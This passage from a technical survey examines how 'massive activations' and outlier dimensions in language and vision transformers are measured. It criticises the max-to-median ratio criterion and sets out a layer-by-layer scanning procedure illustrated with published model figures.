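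| Gemma2-2B | 6.71 | 2.34 | 50.5 |

The ranked values can also be inconsistent with the percentiles. For Qwen3.5-0.8B, the 100th largest magnitude is 3.23 but the top 10% value is 6.28. If both came from the same set, fewer than 100 values would be in the top 10%, so the set would have fewer than 1,000 values. The 10th largest magnitude is 22.5 and the top 1% value is 12.2, so more than 10 values would be in the top 1%, and the set would have more than 1,000. These four figures therefore can't all come from the same set. This test can't rule out a mismatch, because columns in the right order may still come from different sets.

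Chen and colleagues report that Gemma2-2B and Qwen3.5-27B both pass, but the peaks and medians in the table give ratios of only 59 and 742. A possible explanation is that a model passes if any token in any layer qualifies, while the table shows the layer's largest values. Another token in the same layer may have qualified with a lower peak but a much lower median. So even a token-level median needs a label identifying its token, because the token with the largest activation may not have the largest ratio.

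### Fixed thresholds in small and unusual models

Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues measured the max-to-median ratio in Pythia, EleutherAI's suite of nine language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. At the end of training, the ratio was 83 in the smallest model, 2,350 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 3,200 in the largest. Chance variation between texts cannot explain these differences, because the 95% confidence intervals over ten texts were within about 5% of the average for every model.

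Pythia-14M meets neither part of the Sun criterion, since its largest activations are well below 100 and their ratio to the median is far below 1,000. Yet the chart of its layers shows the familiar sharp spike, at layer 3, far above everything else. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues conclude that the thresholds don't suit small models, and track the largest activation regardless of its size.

Their conclusion seems right, but the ratio alone does not support it. A ratio of 83 is well above the Gaussian baseline, but one long token in otherwise random data can produce a ratio above 50, as the ten-token example showed. The stronger evidence, which no ratio can show, is that the large values are confined to particular dimensions and persist across tokens and inputs.

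The scale of the largest activations depends on more than model size. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that they grow with model size in the Pythia, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 families. It also finds peaks of about 15,000 in ResNet18, a small non-transformer image network, compared with about 2,000 in a small vision transformer and 6,000 in a GPT model. It conjectures that width and depth matter, but does not test this.

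In the video model Wan2.1-1.3B, dimension 1188 peaks at 45.4 in the block described earlier, which is far below the floor of 100 but still matters. When *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* set that dimension to zero at selected tokens, the next block's updates to those tokens grew to 1.3 to 1.5 times their normal size.

The other three models that fail in Chen and colleagues' survey all belong to Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family:

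| Model | Peak | Median of the peak's token | Ratio | Peak needed for a ratio of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 | 2.20 | about 55 | 2,200 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 956 | 3.42 | about 280 | 3,420 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | 0.719 | about 184 | 719 |

These models fail because their peaks are low relative to their own medians. Chen and colleagues attribute the failures to a systematically low overall activation scale. The peaks are low for current models, but scale cannot be the whole explanation, because halving every activation in a model leaves the peak-to-median ratio unchanged, and all three peaks exceed the floor of 100.

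If the percentiles cover the whole layer, using a whole-layer median probably would not bring the Qwen3.5 models to a ratio of 1,000, though it might for Qwen2.5-1.5B. The median would have to be less than about a fiftieth of the top 10% value in the 0.8B model, a sixth in the 9B model and between a fourth and a fifth in the 35B model. In the three models that Sun and colleagues tabulate, it is about a third.

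Even with a threshold adjusted for model size, a high ratio to the median does not show that a value is separated from the rest. The small models that McClendon and colleagues trained have ratios within the range of the Pythia models. But their sorted magnitudes have no clear break, while fully trained Pythia models have a few values separated from the rest. The ratio does not capture this difference because the median is too far down the ranking.

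### When the denominator moves

Owen and colleagues provide the clearest example of a misleading ratio. They trained several versions of a one-billion-parameter Llama-style model to see which changes prevent massive activations. KV bias gives the attention blocks an extra learned entry that can absorb attention in place of a real token. Target variance rescaling (TVR) rescales the weights during training to control their variance. Dynamic Tanh (DyT) replaces the normalization layers with a function that squashes large values. The ratios below are calculated from the published maxima and medians.

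| Version | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,416 | 0.8 | about 1,770 |
| KV bias | 1,512 | 3.1 | about 490 |
| TVR | 235 | 0.2 | about 1,180 |
| KV bias + TVR | 158 | 0.7 | about 230 |
| DyT | 47 | 1.8 | about 26 |
| DyT + TVR | 45 | 1.3 | about 35 |

The ratio of the largest activation to the median can mislead because it also depends on how the median changes. KV bias raised the largest activation by 7%, and the ratio fell only because the median nearly quadrupled. TVR cut the largest activation to a sixth of its original value, but the ratio stayed above 1,000 because the median also fell, to a quarter. Judged by the ratio alone, KV bias seems to work and TVR mostly doesn't, even though only TVR reduced the largest activation.

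Owen and colleagues seem to have partly noticed the problem. They judge that KV bias fails to remove massive activations, because the largest magnitudes hardly change. But they define massive activations by the Sun criterion, which the KV bias model no longer meets, with a ratio of about 490. For TVR, they apply the definition strictly and conclude that massive activations persist. That conclusion is sensitive to rounding, since a median printed as 0.2 could be between 0.15 and 0.25, which puts the ratio between 940 and about 1,570.

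Comparing the factors by which the maximum and the median changed shows how much each contributed to a fall in their ratio. With DyT, the ratio fell 68-fold, from about 1,770 to 26, mostly because the maximum fell 30-fold. The median also rose 2.25-fold. With KV bias, the ratio fell only because the median rose.

A falling median can also raise the ratio. McClendon and colleagues continued training a model from a point near its peak activation, using weight decay, a standard method that steadily shrinks the weights. The median magnitude fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. If the largest activation had stayed the same, these drops would have raised the ratio by 12% and 22%.

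Even when the measurements are sound, wording can hide whether the maximum or the median changed. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues call the ratio of the two "massive activations" for convenience. So when they report that massive activations peak early in some layers and keep growing in others, they are describing the ratio. Only separate curves for the maximum and the median could show which one caused these changes.

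### Averages of ratios and ratios of averages

Researchers usually average over several texts, and the order of the steps matters. Suppose that two texts produce the same peak in a layer but different medians:

| | Largest magnitude | Median magnitude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 400 | 0.2 | 2,000 |
| Text B | 400 | 0.8 | 500 |
| Average | 400 | 0.5 | 1,250 |

The average of the two ratios is 1,250, which passes the Sun criterion. The ratio of the averages is 400 / 0.5, or 800, which doesn't. Both are correct calculations. With $M_i$ for the maximum and $m_i$ for the median of text i, the ratio of averages is a weighted average of the individual ratios:

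$$\frac{\sum_i M_i}{\sum_i m_i} = \sum_i w_i\,\frac{M_i}{m_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{m_i}{\sum_j m_j}$$

Dividing the average peak by the average median gives more weight to texts with a high median, which tend to have low peak-to-median ratios. When the peaks are equal across texts, as they nearly are for massive activations, this ratio of averages can never exceed the average of the per-text ratios.

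Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues define an average of ratios in their text, but the formula for their training curves divides the average maximum by the average median. The choice hardly matters in their data, where the ratios vary by at most 7% between texts. Even if all of that variation came from the medians, the two results would differ by only about half a percent. The difference grows roughly with the square of the variation, so it could become substantial in a mixed collection of code, prose and very short texts.

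Averaging hidden states across texts before computing the ratio of the maximum to the median magnitude inflates that ratio. Ordinary activations differ in sign from text to text and partly cancel, while massive activations keep nearly the same value. If the ordinary activations are independent across texts and centered on zero, averaging ten texts shrinks their typical magnitude by a factor of about 3.2 and raises the ratio by the same factor, even though the model hasn't changed.

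### A median near zero

The max-to-median ratio becomes meaningless as the median approaches zero. This rarely happens in a hidden state, but it is common inside feed-forward blocks that use a ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. If more than half of the inputs are negative, the median of the outputs is exactly zero and the ratio is undefined. If slightly fewer than half are negative, the median can be so close to zero that the ratio is arbitrary. For example, the values 0, 0, 0.01, 1 and 3 have a ratio of 300. Changing the middle value to 0.001 raises the ratio to 3,000, although the largest value is still 3.

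Newer designs may cause the same problem in other parts of the network. *Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations* describes training models in which every activation that enters a weight matrix is sparse, with many entries equal to zero. The method combines a squared ReLU with a step that keeps only the K largest values. If K is less than half of the entries, the median is zero. Adding a small constant to the denominator of the max-to-median ratio would prevent division by zero, but the ratio would then depend mainly on the constant. It is better to report the share of zeros and compare the maximum with the median of the nonzero entries, or with the RMS.

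### What to report

A median is safe to use when the reader can see which values it covers and how it changes. The most useful display is a logarithmic chart that shows the median and several of the largest magnitudes in each layer as separate curves. The ratio of the largest magnitudes to the median can accompany this chart but should not replace it. A comparison between two models, or between two points in training, should report the change in the largest magnitudes and the change in the median separately.

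Each published ratio should also come with the texts and layer used, and whether the median covers all tokens or only the one with the peak. Reporting both medians takes almost no extra work. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the entry would list a peak of 7,968, a ratio of 574 within the peak's token, and a ratio for the whole layer, which is probably above 5,800. Percentiles should be computed over one of the same sets of activations and labeled with the set used. If the numbers are averages over texts, the report should give the order of the calculation steps and the spread between texts.

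A pass or fail label under the Sun criterion is then optional. It is convenient for models of the size and type that Sun and colleagues studied. For other models, the magnitudes, the two medians and the gaps between the largest values are more informative, and readers who prefer another threshold can apply it to these values.

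## Scanning trained models layer by layer

The statistics so far describe one hidden state at a time. Researchers run many texts through a model and collect the same statistics at every layer to learn where in the model extreme values appear and whether they recur. The calculation is simple, but the results depend on several settings that papers often don't report.

### The procedure

1. Choose the texts. Fix their number, length and subjects, and use the same texts for every model.
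2. Cut each text into tokens with the model's own tokenizer, and note whether a BOS token comes first.
3. Attach hooks. A hook is a small function that the software calls each time a chosen part of the network produces its output. Every layer's hidden state needs one, and hooks on the attention and feed-forward blocks are a useful addition. Label each table of numbers with the part it came from.
4. Run each text through the model without changing any weights. Skip padding tokens, convert the outputs to 32-bit numbers and take absolute values.
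5. For each text and layer, keep the k largest magnitudes together with their tokens and dimensions.
6. Add all of the layer's magnitudes to a running estimate of its percentiles.
7. After the last text, plot each layer's maximum and median on a logarithmic axis, and list the tokens and dimensions that hold the largest values.

Running statistics are necessary because storing all the activations is impractical. In a model the size of LLaMA2-7B, the texts that Chen and colleagues used would produce about 2.6 trillion hidden-state activations, or five terabytes at two bytes each.

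Tracking the largest values this way is exact, because the k largest magnitudes so far must be among the previous k largest and the new text's k largest. Percentiles can't be tracked exactly this way, but a histogram can approximate them closely. If each bin's upper edge is 1% above its lower edge, about 2,300 bins cover every magnitude from 0.0001 to a million, and a percentile read from them is off by at most 1%.

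Layer numbers also need a stated convention, because papers number layers differently. Sun and colleagues start from 1, while *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026), which examines a robot-control model, starts from 0. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* numbers blocks instead, with two per layer, so its block 4 is the feed-forward block of layer 2.

### What to read besides hidden states

A hidden state is a running total of block outputs, so it doesn't show which block added a large value. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* therefore plots the outputs of individual blocks next to the hidden states. In the hidden states, the largest magnitudes rise sharply in an early layer, stay level through most of the network and drop near the end. The block outputs show that one or two early blocks add the extreme values, and one or a few late blocks cancel them by adding nearly the same values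 with the opposite sign. The blocks in between typically contribute 100 to 1,000 times less to the affected dimensions.

Here are the layers that contain these blocks in six of the models:

| Model | Number of layers | Values appear in layer | Values cancel in layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 32 | 2 | 31 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 40 | 4 | 39 and 40 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 4 and 5 | 27 and 28 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 5 | 45 to 48 |
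| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 7 | 35 and 36 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 7 | 40 |

A scan that saves only the final layer's output would miss the massive activations in all six.

Chen and colleagues recorded six kinds of output: the token embeddings (the vectors the model looks up before the first layer), hidden states, attention outputs, feed-forward outputs, the inputs to the nonlinear function inside the feed-forward block, and the output of the final normalization. The global maximum was in the hidden states in 22 of their 24 models. The exceptions were OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, where it was in a feed-forward output, and Qwen3.5-0.8B, where it was in the output of the final normalization.

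A feed-forward block's output is added to the hidden state, but it can exceed the hidden states before and after it in magnitude if it has the opposite sign to the value already there. For example, adding 50 to −30 gives 20. The peak in GPT-OSS-20B may therefore come from a block that cancels an earlier extreme value, and a scan of hidden states alone would underestimate the largest number the model has to compute.

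A token can even look extreme by one measure and unusually small by another. In the robot-control model, the BOS token has an activation between 1,049 and 3,784 times the median in every layer except the first, and it meets the Sun criterion in each of them. The attention block, however, computes a "value vector" from each token and mixes these vectors instead of the hidden states. In layer 1, *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* reports a length of 0.73 for the BOS token's value vector, compared with medians of 12.50 for image tokens and 6.19 for language tokens. A search for unusually large value vectors would therefore miss the BOS token, the only one with an extreme hidden state.

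### With or without a BOS token

Sun and colleagues left out the BOS token in their main experiments. When they added it, the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B stayed at the same positions and dimensions, but some of those in Mixtral-8x7B moved to the BOS token. They left the wider effect of the BOS token for later work.

Owen and colleagues then scanned each of their models with and without a BOS token and found that whether a model appears to have massive activations at all can depend on the token. Google's Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B had them only with the token. The Gemma 3 models had them either way, but much smaller ones without the token.

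The same experiments show why a Gemma scan without the BOS token is hard to interpret. The table gives perplexity on WikiText, a standard set of encyclopedia articles:

| Model | With BOS | Without BOS | Massive activations without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 311 million | None |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.05 | 57.14 | None |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 122.60 | None |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 8.47 | Smaller |
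| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 14.35 | Smaller |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 5.13 | 5.12 | Present |
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 5.00 | Present |

Gemma-7B can barely predict text without its BOS token, so the absence of massive activations in that condition is weak evidence about the model in normal use. It also doesn't establish that the missing activations caused the failure, since removing the token changes what every later token can attend to.

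Massive activations can occur without a BOS token. Qwen3-4B has none, yet Shi and colleagues found that one token's hidden state became extreme after a single layer. From then on, its direction stayed nearly the same across layers and across inputs from different tasks. The sensible default is to include a BOS token only if the model was trained with one, and to run the other condition as a check. Chen and colleagues do not say whether they included one, so their figures for the Gemma models are hard to compare with those of Owen and colleagues.

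### Text length

A text has to be long enough to contain the tokens that carry massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, a text has four massive activations if it contains a full stop or a line break, and only two otherwise. Extra length beyond that may add little, since in Mixtral-8x7B the tokens with massive activations are mostly near the beginning, even in texts of 4,096 tokens.

A single run on long texts also gives the results for shortened versions of them. In a standard language model, the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so cutting off the end of a text leaves the remaining rows of the hidden state unchanged, apart from small rounding differences. Recording the largest magnitude at each token position therefore shows how the maximum grows with text length. If it doesn't rise over the last thousand positions, it probably won't rise in somewhat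 longer texts either.

A maximum over a finite set of texts is a lower bound on what the model can produce, so any estimate for untested texts is still a guess. Chen and colleagues stopped at 4,096 tokens, although several of their models accept 32,000 to 128,000. They say they cannot tell whether the maxima grow, level off or move elsewhere in longer texts.

### Number formats

Models usually run with 16-bit numbers, and one common 16-bit format, float16, cannot represent anything above about 65,500. The largest activations in Gemma 3 exceed this limit, so they become infinity and can corrupt later calculations. Owen and colleagues used float16 by default but had to switch to 32-bit numbers for all the Gemma 3 models. Even a modest activation can overflow in float16 if the scan squares it to compute an RMS, because the square of 256 is already too large. Step 4 therefore converts the numbers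 first.

The other format, bfloat16, has a far wider range but keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 4,096 and 8,192, the numbers it can represent are 32 apart. Between 524,288 and 1,048,576, they are 4,096 apart.

Chen and colleagues do not state their number format, but their results indicate that it was bfloat16. Their large ranked values are all exact multiples of the gap between adjacent bfloat16 numbers of that size. For example, the peak of 7,968 in Qwen2.5-1.5B is 249 × 32, and the 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it is 170 × 4,096. A finer format would be unlikely to produce this pattern in every row by chance. The gaps are less than 1% of the value, too small to matter when deciding whether an activation is massive, but rounding to them affects comparisons between nearly equal maxima and creates exact ties.

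### The first systematic scan

Sun and colleagues carried out the first systematic scan for massive activations in 2024. They ran 100 sequences of 4,096 tokens from RedPajama, a public collection of training text, through a range of language models. At each layer, they recorded the three largest magnitudes and the median, each averaged over the sequences.

The plateau from layer 2 to layer 30 in LLaMA2-7B starts abruptly and ends in a decline. In LLaMA2-13B the massive activations appear in layer 4, in Mistral-7B in layer 2 and in LLaMA2-70B in layer 9. Through most of the middle layers, each of the three largest magnitudes stays at the same token and dimension. Sun and colleagues conclude that the values do not build up gradually over many layers. This fits the block outputs described above, where *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* locates the large additions in layer 2 of LLaMA2-7B and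 layer 4 of LLaMA2-13B.

The sudden jump is common but not universal. Owen and colleagues report that the values accumulate over many layers in Microsoft's Phi-2 and Meta's OPT models, and rise in several steps in Falcon-2-11B.

The dimensions depend on the model but not on the text:

| Model | Dimensions | Tokens with massive activations |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 1415 and 2533 | The first token, and the first full stop or line break |
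| LLaMA2-13B | 2100 and 4743 | The first token only |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2070 and 3398 | The first token, punctuation and some words such as "and" and "of" |

A dimension's number is comparable between two models only if one derives from the other. Dimension 1415 of LLaMA2-7B, for example, doesn't correspond to dimension 1415 of an unrelated network. Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B have the same anomalous dimension, 2070, which Sun and colleagues take as a hint that Mistral AI built Mixtral from Mistral-7B.

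The three rows also represent the three classes of token position that Sun and colleagues found. GPT-2 and MPT, like LLaMA2-13B, have massive activations only at the first token. LLaMA2-7B and its chat version have the same pattern. The largest class, whose positions include punctuation and words of little meaning, contains LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2, among others. In LLaMA2-70B, even the digit "2" can carry a massive activation, but only in some contexts, such as dates.

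Sun and colleagues suggest that words with little meaning are good places to store a constant, because overwriting them loses little information. But Owen and colleagues later found massive activations at meaningful tokens too, such as "polished", "mass" and "cold", in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Falcon-7B. The information lost by overwriting a token may still influence where massive activations occur, but they are not limited to tokens with little meaning.

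In the 2024 scan, the largest activations varied little from text to text relative to their size. In LLaMA2-13B, the largest activation averaged −1,277.5 over the 100 texts, with a standard deviation of only 14.6. An ordinary activation of the same model, at the top 10% of magnitudes, averaged −0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.8. A value that hardly changes with the text cannot carry much information about it, so it may serve as a constant in later calculations. But a scan cannot show whether the model's performance depends on that constant. Owen and colleagues had to change the values of massive activations to find out, and found that performance depended on some but not others.

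### The 2026 survey

Chen and colleagues scanned newer models and far more text. Their main comparison covers 24 models from eight families: Alibaba's Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma2 and Gemma3, Ling, and GPT-OSS. They used 5,000 texts, about 93% of which were 4,096 tokens long. These included 850 texts from each of four categories (mathematics or science, code, English web pages, and reference-style writing), plus 400 in Chinese and 300 in less common languages.

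Massive activations were as common as in older models. Twenty of the 24 models meet the Sun criterion, and whether the other four fail depends partly on the choice of median, as described earlier. The global maxima range from 122 in Qwen3.5-0.8B to 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it.

Parameter count explains only part of this range. Within most families, larger models have larger peaks, although Gemma2-9B peaks below Gemma2-2B. Differences between families are much greater. Four models with 27 to 32 billion parameters have global maxima of about 1,850 (Qwen3.5-27B), 30,848 (Qwen2.5-32B), 35,328 (Qwen3-32B) and 696,320 (Gemma3-27B-it), a nearly 400-fold range. Peaks do not consistently grow or shrink from one generation to the next. They grew from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 and from Gemma2 to Gemma3, but shrank sharply from Qwen3 to Qwen3.5.

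These figures are global maxima. The survey's main table often gives lower values, because for models that pass the Sun criterion it lists the largest values in one representative layer. For Qwen3.5-27B, the table's largest value is 167, about a tenth of the global maximum. A rounding scale based on that table could therefore be far too small.

### Two patterns across depth

Chen and colleagues sort the layer-by-layer curves into two broad patterns. In Qwen2.5 and GPT-OSS, the maximum jumps in an early or middle layer and stays high, as in LLaMA2-7B. In Qwen3.5 and Gemma, it grows more smoothly and often peaks late. They divide the curves by eye and do not test the division with a numerical rule, so borderline models could belong to either group.

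Owen and colleagues independently saw the rising pattern in Gemma-2-2B and the Gemma 3 models. They point out that these models normalize both the input and the output of each block, whereas models with a plateau usually normalize only the input. This difference is a plausible explanation for the rising pattern, but the models also differ in many other ways.

The curve of the maximum can also miss a change among the ordinary tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds that the BOS token in Gemma-7B has a very long vector from the start, and the model does not lengthen it further. The vectors of the other tokens shrink in the early layers and grow again in the late ones, so the BOS token stands out most in the middle of the network. A plot of the median vector length would show this change.

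### Why the top hundred values can be nearly equal

In the survey's data for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the ten largest values are all exactly 7,968, and the 100th largest is 7,776. As with Qwen2.5-7B, this is probably because many texts each produce the same extreme activation.

Copies at the first token can be especially close. Su and colleagues note in their study of hybrid models that the first token cannot attend to later tokens, so texts that begin with the same token have the same hidden state at that position. Rounding to bfloat16 then turns close values into exact ties. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the largest value is only six rounding steps above the 100th largest.

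In a pooled list, copies of the largest activation can therefore push other massive activations far down the ranking. In LLaMA2-7B, 5,000 texts would fill roughly the first 5,000 ranks with copies of the same activation, and the second massive activation, with a magnitude of about 1,500, would rank below them all. Keeping a separate list for each text, as in step 5, or grouping the pooled list by dimension and token avoids this.

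A steep drop in a pooled list is also informative, because it shows that few tokens come near the peak. For example, Chen and colleagues scanned Ling-mini at four stages of its training. After 5 trillion training tokens, its ten largest values were all 7,648, but the 100th was only 1,976. After 20 trillion, the largest was 10,240 and the 100th was 8,512. If the lists pool all 5,000 texts, values near the peak were rare in the chosen layer at the early stage and much more common at the end. The maximum rose by about a third, which gives little sign of this change.

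### Comparing related models

The survey also compares models that are similar except in one main respect. All figures are global maxima:

| Comparison | Sample | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts against dense | 2 pairs | 1,512 against 35,328; 132 against about 1,850 |
| Instruction-tuned against base | 3 pairs | 7,968 against 7,968; 13,312 against 13,248; 22,144 against 30,848 |
| Vision-language against text-only | 2 pairs | 8,256 against 13,248; 22,144 against 30,848 |
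| Length of training | 1 model at 4 stages | 7,648; 9,024; 9,600; 10,240 |

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the usual feed-forward block with many smaller ones, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token, whereas a dense model runs all its weights. In the two pairs, the mixture-of-experts model's peak is lower than the dense model's by a factor of 23.4 for Qwen3 and 14.0 for Qwen3.5.

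These are the largest differences in the table, but two pairs from one company are weak evidence for a general effect. Other mixture-of-experts models have large peaks. Ling-mini reaches 10,240, GPT-OSS-20B reaches at least 43,008, and Sun and colleagues measured 7,100 in Mixtral-8x7B. At most, the comparison suggests that something about these Qwen models keeps the peaks low, which could be the experts, the training recipe or both.

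Instruction tuning, which trains a model further to follow requests, has less effect. In the 7B model, the maximum rose from 13,248 to 13,312, but this is one bfloat16 step and is best read as no change. In the 32B model, the maximum fell by more than a quarter, but the middle layers hardly changed. Chen and colleagues found that tuning mainly lowers the peaks in late layers.

The figures for the 32B model fit this well. In the base model, the table's representative layer has a peak of 22,144, below the global maximum of 30,848. The instruction-tuned and vision-language versions both have a global maximum of exactly 22,144. They may have kept the base model's plateau and lost only a higher peak in another layer. If so, comparing global maxima makes a local change look like a change to the whole model, and only the layer-by-layer curve can distinguish the two.

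Ling-mini's maximum rose by 34% in total during training, well above the variation of up to 10.1% that Chen and colleagues found between random subsets of their texts. The last two increases between stages, of about 6% and 7%, are within that range and could be due to chance, although using the same texts at all four stages removes some of that variation. The subset check covered only four models, so nobody knows how much Ling-mini's maximum varies.

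These comparisons can't establish a cause, because the paired models may also differ in training data, learning rate or other details that their makers haven't published. Using more texts would make the measurement of each maximum more precise but would not solve this problem. Establishing a cause requires a training run in which the researcher changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed.

### Models that mix two kinds of attention

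The hybrid models mentioned earlier use full attention, which compares each token with all earlier ones, in only a few layers. The other layers use linear attention, which updates a fixed-size summary with each new token.

A standard scan can obscure the pattern that Su and colleagues found in these models, because the token with the largest activation often changes from one layer to the next and the curve of per-layer maxima can combine values from several tokens. They therefore follow one token per text through the network, choosing the one that receives the most attention from later tokens, averaged over all full-attention layers. At each layer, they record the token's largest activation magnitude across all dimensions. Because they choose the token by attention alone, they do not assume that its activations are large.

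The first models tested have 24 layers, two of which use full attention, and cover five types of linear attention at two sizes. The activations of the chosen token peak immediately before a full-attention layer and fall afterwards. Across 500 texts, the highest value in a run of linear layers occurred in the last layer before full attention 99.4% to 100% of the time. Each run has 11 layers, so chance would give 9.1%.

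The result is less distinctive than that comparison makes it look, because ordinary tokens also peaked there in 41% to 94% of cases. The height of the peak separates the two groups much better. For the token that attracts attention, the peak was on average about 2 to 28 times the highest earlier value in the run, compared with at most about 1.5 times for ordinary tokens.

With more full-attention layers, the separate peaks merge into a plateau. Su and colleagues measured how much of the peak remained in the linear layers between two full-attention layers, as a percentage of the lower neighboring peak. On average, 5% to 47% remained when one layer in 12 used full attention, and 78% to nearly 100% when one in three did. A model with full attention in every layer has the familiar long plateau. This suggests that the shape depends on how often the network uses full attention, with the plateau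 in standard transformers at one end of a range.

The pattern recurs, less clearly, in 12 public models with 1.2 to 397 billion parameters. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H-8B, the chosen token peaked before full attention in 75% of cases, compared with 84% for one of the two ordinary comparison tokens. In Nemotron-H-47B, its peak was only about 1.2 times the highest earlier value, no more than for an ordinary token. In all 12 models, however, the chosen token has higher values between the peaks than either ordinary token.

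Qwen3.5 is one of these hybrids, with three linear layers for each full-attention layer, which may help explain why Chen and colleagues saw a gradual rise in it. They plotted the maximum over all tokens, so their result is compatible with that of Su and colleagues, who followed one token and found peaks and plateaus that line up with the full-attention layers. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, that token's largest activation averages about 20 between peaks, compared with about 2 for ordinary tokens, so a search with a fixed floor of 100 would miss the plateau.

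GPT-OSS-20B alternates between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to nearby tokens. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* suggests that this makes the strength of its attention sink go up and down. In the local layers, most tokens are too far from the BOS token to attend to it. A weak sink in one layer therefore doesn't mean that the massive activation that causes it has disappeared.

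### Vision models

In a vision transformer, each image patch can attend to all the others, so there is no first token that every other token depends on. Sun and colleagues still found massive activations in the large versions of two such models, OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2. Each image produced fewer than four, always in the same dimensions but in patches that varied from image to image.

They also appear later than in most language models. In the 24-layer CLIP model, they first occur in layer 13. In the large DINOv2 model, they disappear before the final output, so a scan has to include the intermediate layers.

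The large version of a third model, MAE, has no massive activations, only the outlier dimension described earlier (927). The smallest DINOv2 model has no massive activations either, so results for one size do not carry over to a whole family.

Some vision models include registers, which are extra learned tokens that do not correspond to any part of the image. In the largest DINOv2 model with registers, Sun and colleagues found massive activations only in register 3, so a scan restricted to image patches would miss them.

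Other vision scans measure the length of each patch's vector. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) tracks the longest patch vector after every attention and feed-forward block over 1,000 images, and finds that unusually long vectors emerge at layer 6. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) examines the whole distribution of lengths, which, unlike the maximum, can distinguish a separate group of long vectors from a long tail. OpenCLIP-B has a small, clearly separate group, DeiT3-S has a long tail without a separate group, and DINOv2-B has a narrow, symmetric distribution.

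In Meta's later model *DINOv3* (2025), registers solved the problem of overly long patch vectors, but a few dimensions still had exceptionally large values. These values grew with depth and were largest in the final layer, whereas in most language models they decline in the late layers.

Scans of models that generate images also need to record the denoising step, because these models start from random noise and remove it in many steps, and activations can change between steps. Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 in *Massive Activations Are the Key to Local Detail Synthesis in Diffusion Transformers*. Its dimension 810 is large at every image token and in every layer. The dimension's value stayed close to 150 across 1,000 text prompts but rose steadily as the noise decreased. Gan and colleagues call these values massive activations, although a dimension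 that is large at every token better fits the definition of an outlier dimension.

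## Dimensions that stay large across many tokens

Outlier dimensions are large at many tokens and layers, so one can find them by counting how often each dimension exceeds a cutoff. Researchers began looking for them in 2021, three years before Sun and colleagues described massive activations.

### Outlier weights in BERT

*BERT Busters* (Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues, 2021) describes an early search that used weights instead of activations. It studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words. Every BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm, which multiplies each dimension by a learned gain and adds a learned bias, so an extreme gain or bias can make a dimension of the hidden state large across all tokens.

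Kovaleva and colleagues flag a dimension if its gain and its bias both lie at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean, in at least half of the layers. BERT-base has 12 layers and 768 dimensions, and only dimensions 308 and 381 meet this criterion.

Chance is unlikely to explain a dimension whose gain and bias are both extreme in many layers. If the gains and biases were independent Gaussian noise, about two of the 768 gains in each layer would pass the three-standard-deviation cutoff. A dimension with both an extreme gain and an extreme bias would appear about once in 180 layers, and the same dimension would almost never have both in six layers.

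Kovaleva and colleagues already had to adjust the cutoffs for some models, lowering the layer requirement to one third for BERT-large and the distance to two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT. Two releases of BERT-base, from Google and from the model library Hugging Face, have their outliers in different dimensions even though they share the same design.

Setting a dimension's gain and bias to zero makes its output zero for every token. Kovaleva and colleagues did this for both outlier dimensions in all 12 layers of BERT-base, which changed 48 weights and raised the model's prediction error (cross-entropy) from 2.30 to 4.53. Doing the same to random pairs of dimensions raised it only to 2.31. They then zeroed the 24 largest biases wherever they occurred, together with the matching gains, and the error rose only to 3.42. Size alone does not explain the damage, and it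 also seems to matter that the outliers occupy the same positions in every layer.

### How one dimension can dominate cosine similarity

Suppose two tokens have the vectors (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, 1, −1, −1). The products of their entries add up to zero, so their cosine similarity is 0. Now give both tokens a fifth entry of 10. The products add up to 100 and each vector has a squared length of 104, so their cosine similarity rises to 100/104, or about 0.96.

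Because cosine similarity is a sum over dimensions, each dimension's contribution is easy to calculate:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) averaged these contributions over 500,000 random pairs of tokens in four models with 768 dimensions each. In layer 11 of the language model XLNet, one dimension accounted for 99.6% of the average similarity. In Word2Vec and GloVe, older models that give every word one fixed vector, no dimension accounted for more than about 11%.

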